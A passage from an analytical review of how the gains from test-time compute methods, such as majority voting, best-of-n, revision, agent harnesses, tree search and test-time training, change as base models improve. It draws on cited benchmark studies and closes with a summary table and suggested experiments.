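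The theory contradicts the results of McFadyen and colleagues less directly than it seems to. In Levi's model, each attempt uses the same amount of compute however many there are. In their comparison, each of ten runs had a tenth of the tokens, so adding a run shortened all the others. They also measured the gain in points, while the exponent describes the share of failures that remain. The theory is harder to reconcile with the findings on reinforcement learning, where training often lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts.

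### When the score is near the ceiling

A strong model has few errors left to fix, so a method's gain can look small in accuracy points but large as a share of errors removed. In Loo's MATH-500 tests, extra samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 1.6 points, but that removed 80% of its errors. The much weaker model in the 2022 voting experiment gained 17.9 points, which removed about two-fifths of its errors.

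Voting removed a larger share of errors on the newer model, though the benchmarks and the ways of choosing an answer differ, and the 80% figure is based on at most eight problems. However, on 1,000 questions, the 2022 method, with 40 samples each, wrote 39,000 extra answers to fix 179 errors, or 218 per error. Gemini, with 15 samples each, wrote 14,000 extra answers to fix 16 errors, or 875 per error. So voting can keep removing a good share of the errors while needing more extra answers to fix each one.

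### Evidence that extra compute still pays

On some benchmarks, newer models make better use of a large token budget for a single run. In the runs by McFadyen and colleagues, once a model had begun to solve tasks, each tenfold increase in tokens generally helped newer models more than older ones on the Cyber CTFs, TerminalBench and FrontierMath. There was little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. All six models run on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten run on the Cyber CTFs were still improving at 50 million.

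Gains from a harness can also grow as the base model improves. Hu and colleagues tested mini-SWE-agent and a more elaborate harness, OpenCode, with five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models. In repairing existing software, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. But when the models had to write a whole program from scratch, only the newest ones consistently benefited from OpenCode. On the full set of 200 from-scratch tasks, it added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

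OpenCode processed about twice as many input tokens as mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.7-Max on the repair tasks, so the budgets in these runs were not equal. Hu and colleagues also turned off thinking mode for every model, so the results can't show how much of a harness's work a reasoning model would do itself.

Before running its test, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for frontier models than for mid-tier ones on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that the test's result was the opposite, and that the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions.

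In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, and found a solution that a proof checker accepted. That is up to 100 years of work by a single agent. A proof checker can pick out a correct answer, so every gain in coverage becomes a gain in accuracy. But nobody has published a run with a tenth as many agents, or with the same number of agents and an older model, so the result doesn't show how the gain from parallel work changes as models improve.

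### How long each method's gain has lasted

The table lists the methods with the most lasting gains first. Revision and best-of-n each have two rows because the evidence differs depending on where the check comes from.

| Method | What happened on better base models | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revision with outside feedback | The gain held up on Humanity's Last Exam, and Poetiq's software still worked on a newer model | The feedback on the exam came from the answer key |
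| Majority voting | It gained fewer points but removed about a quarter of errors from both reasoning and other models on MATH-500 | That benchmark is now easy, and the models were not successive releases |
| Best-of-n with a reliable check | Ten runs beat one on average, but by less for newer models | The runs measured coverage at matched limits |
| Revision without feedback | The gain fell on three of five benchmarks, stayed flat on one and rose on one | The trends are weak and rest on six models |
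| Tree search | With strong coding agents, no search strategy beat a plain session | The tests covered machine-learning tasks only |
| Best-of-n with a learned verifier | Untested | |
| Test-time training | Untested | |

"Untested" means that none of the experiments described so far checks whether the gain survives a better base model. For learned verifiers, the missing experiment would keep the same verifier and change the model that writes the answers. The gain could fall even if coverage rose, because the new model's wrong answers might be harder to catch. Retraining the verifier for each model would be a separate experiment, and its compute count would have to include the retraining.

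Nguyen and Trinh came close to testing this for test-time training. They ran NVARC with and without its training on each puzzle, but only in the released version. Running the same comparison on their improved versions would show whether test-time training adds less when the model is better prepared.

The evidence on tree search for mathematics has a similar gap, because the recent experiments did not include models that write long chains of thought. A direct test would run the same search with Qwen3's long reasoning on and off, and compare each result with best-of-n at the same number of tokens.
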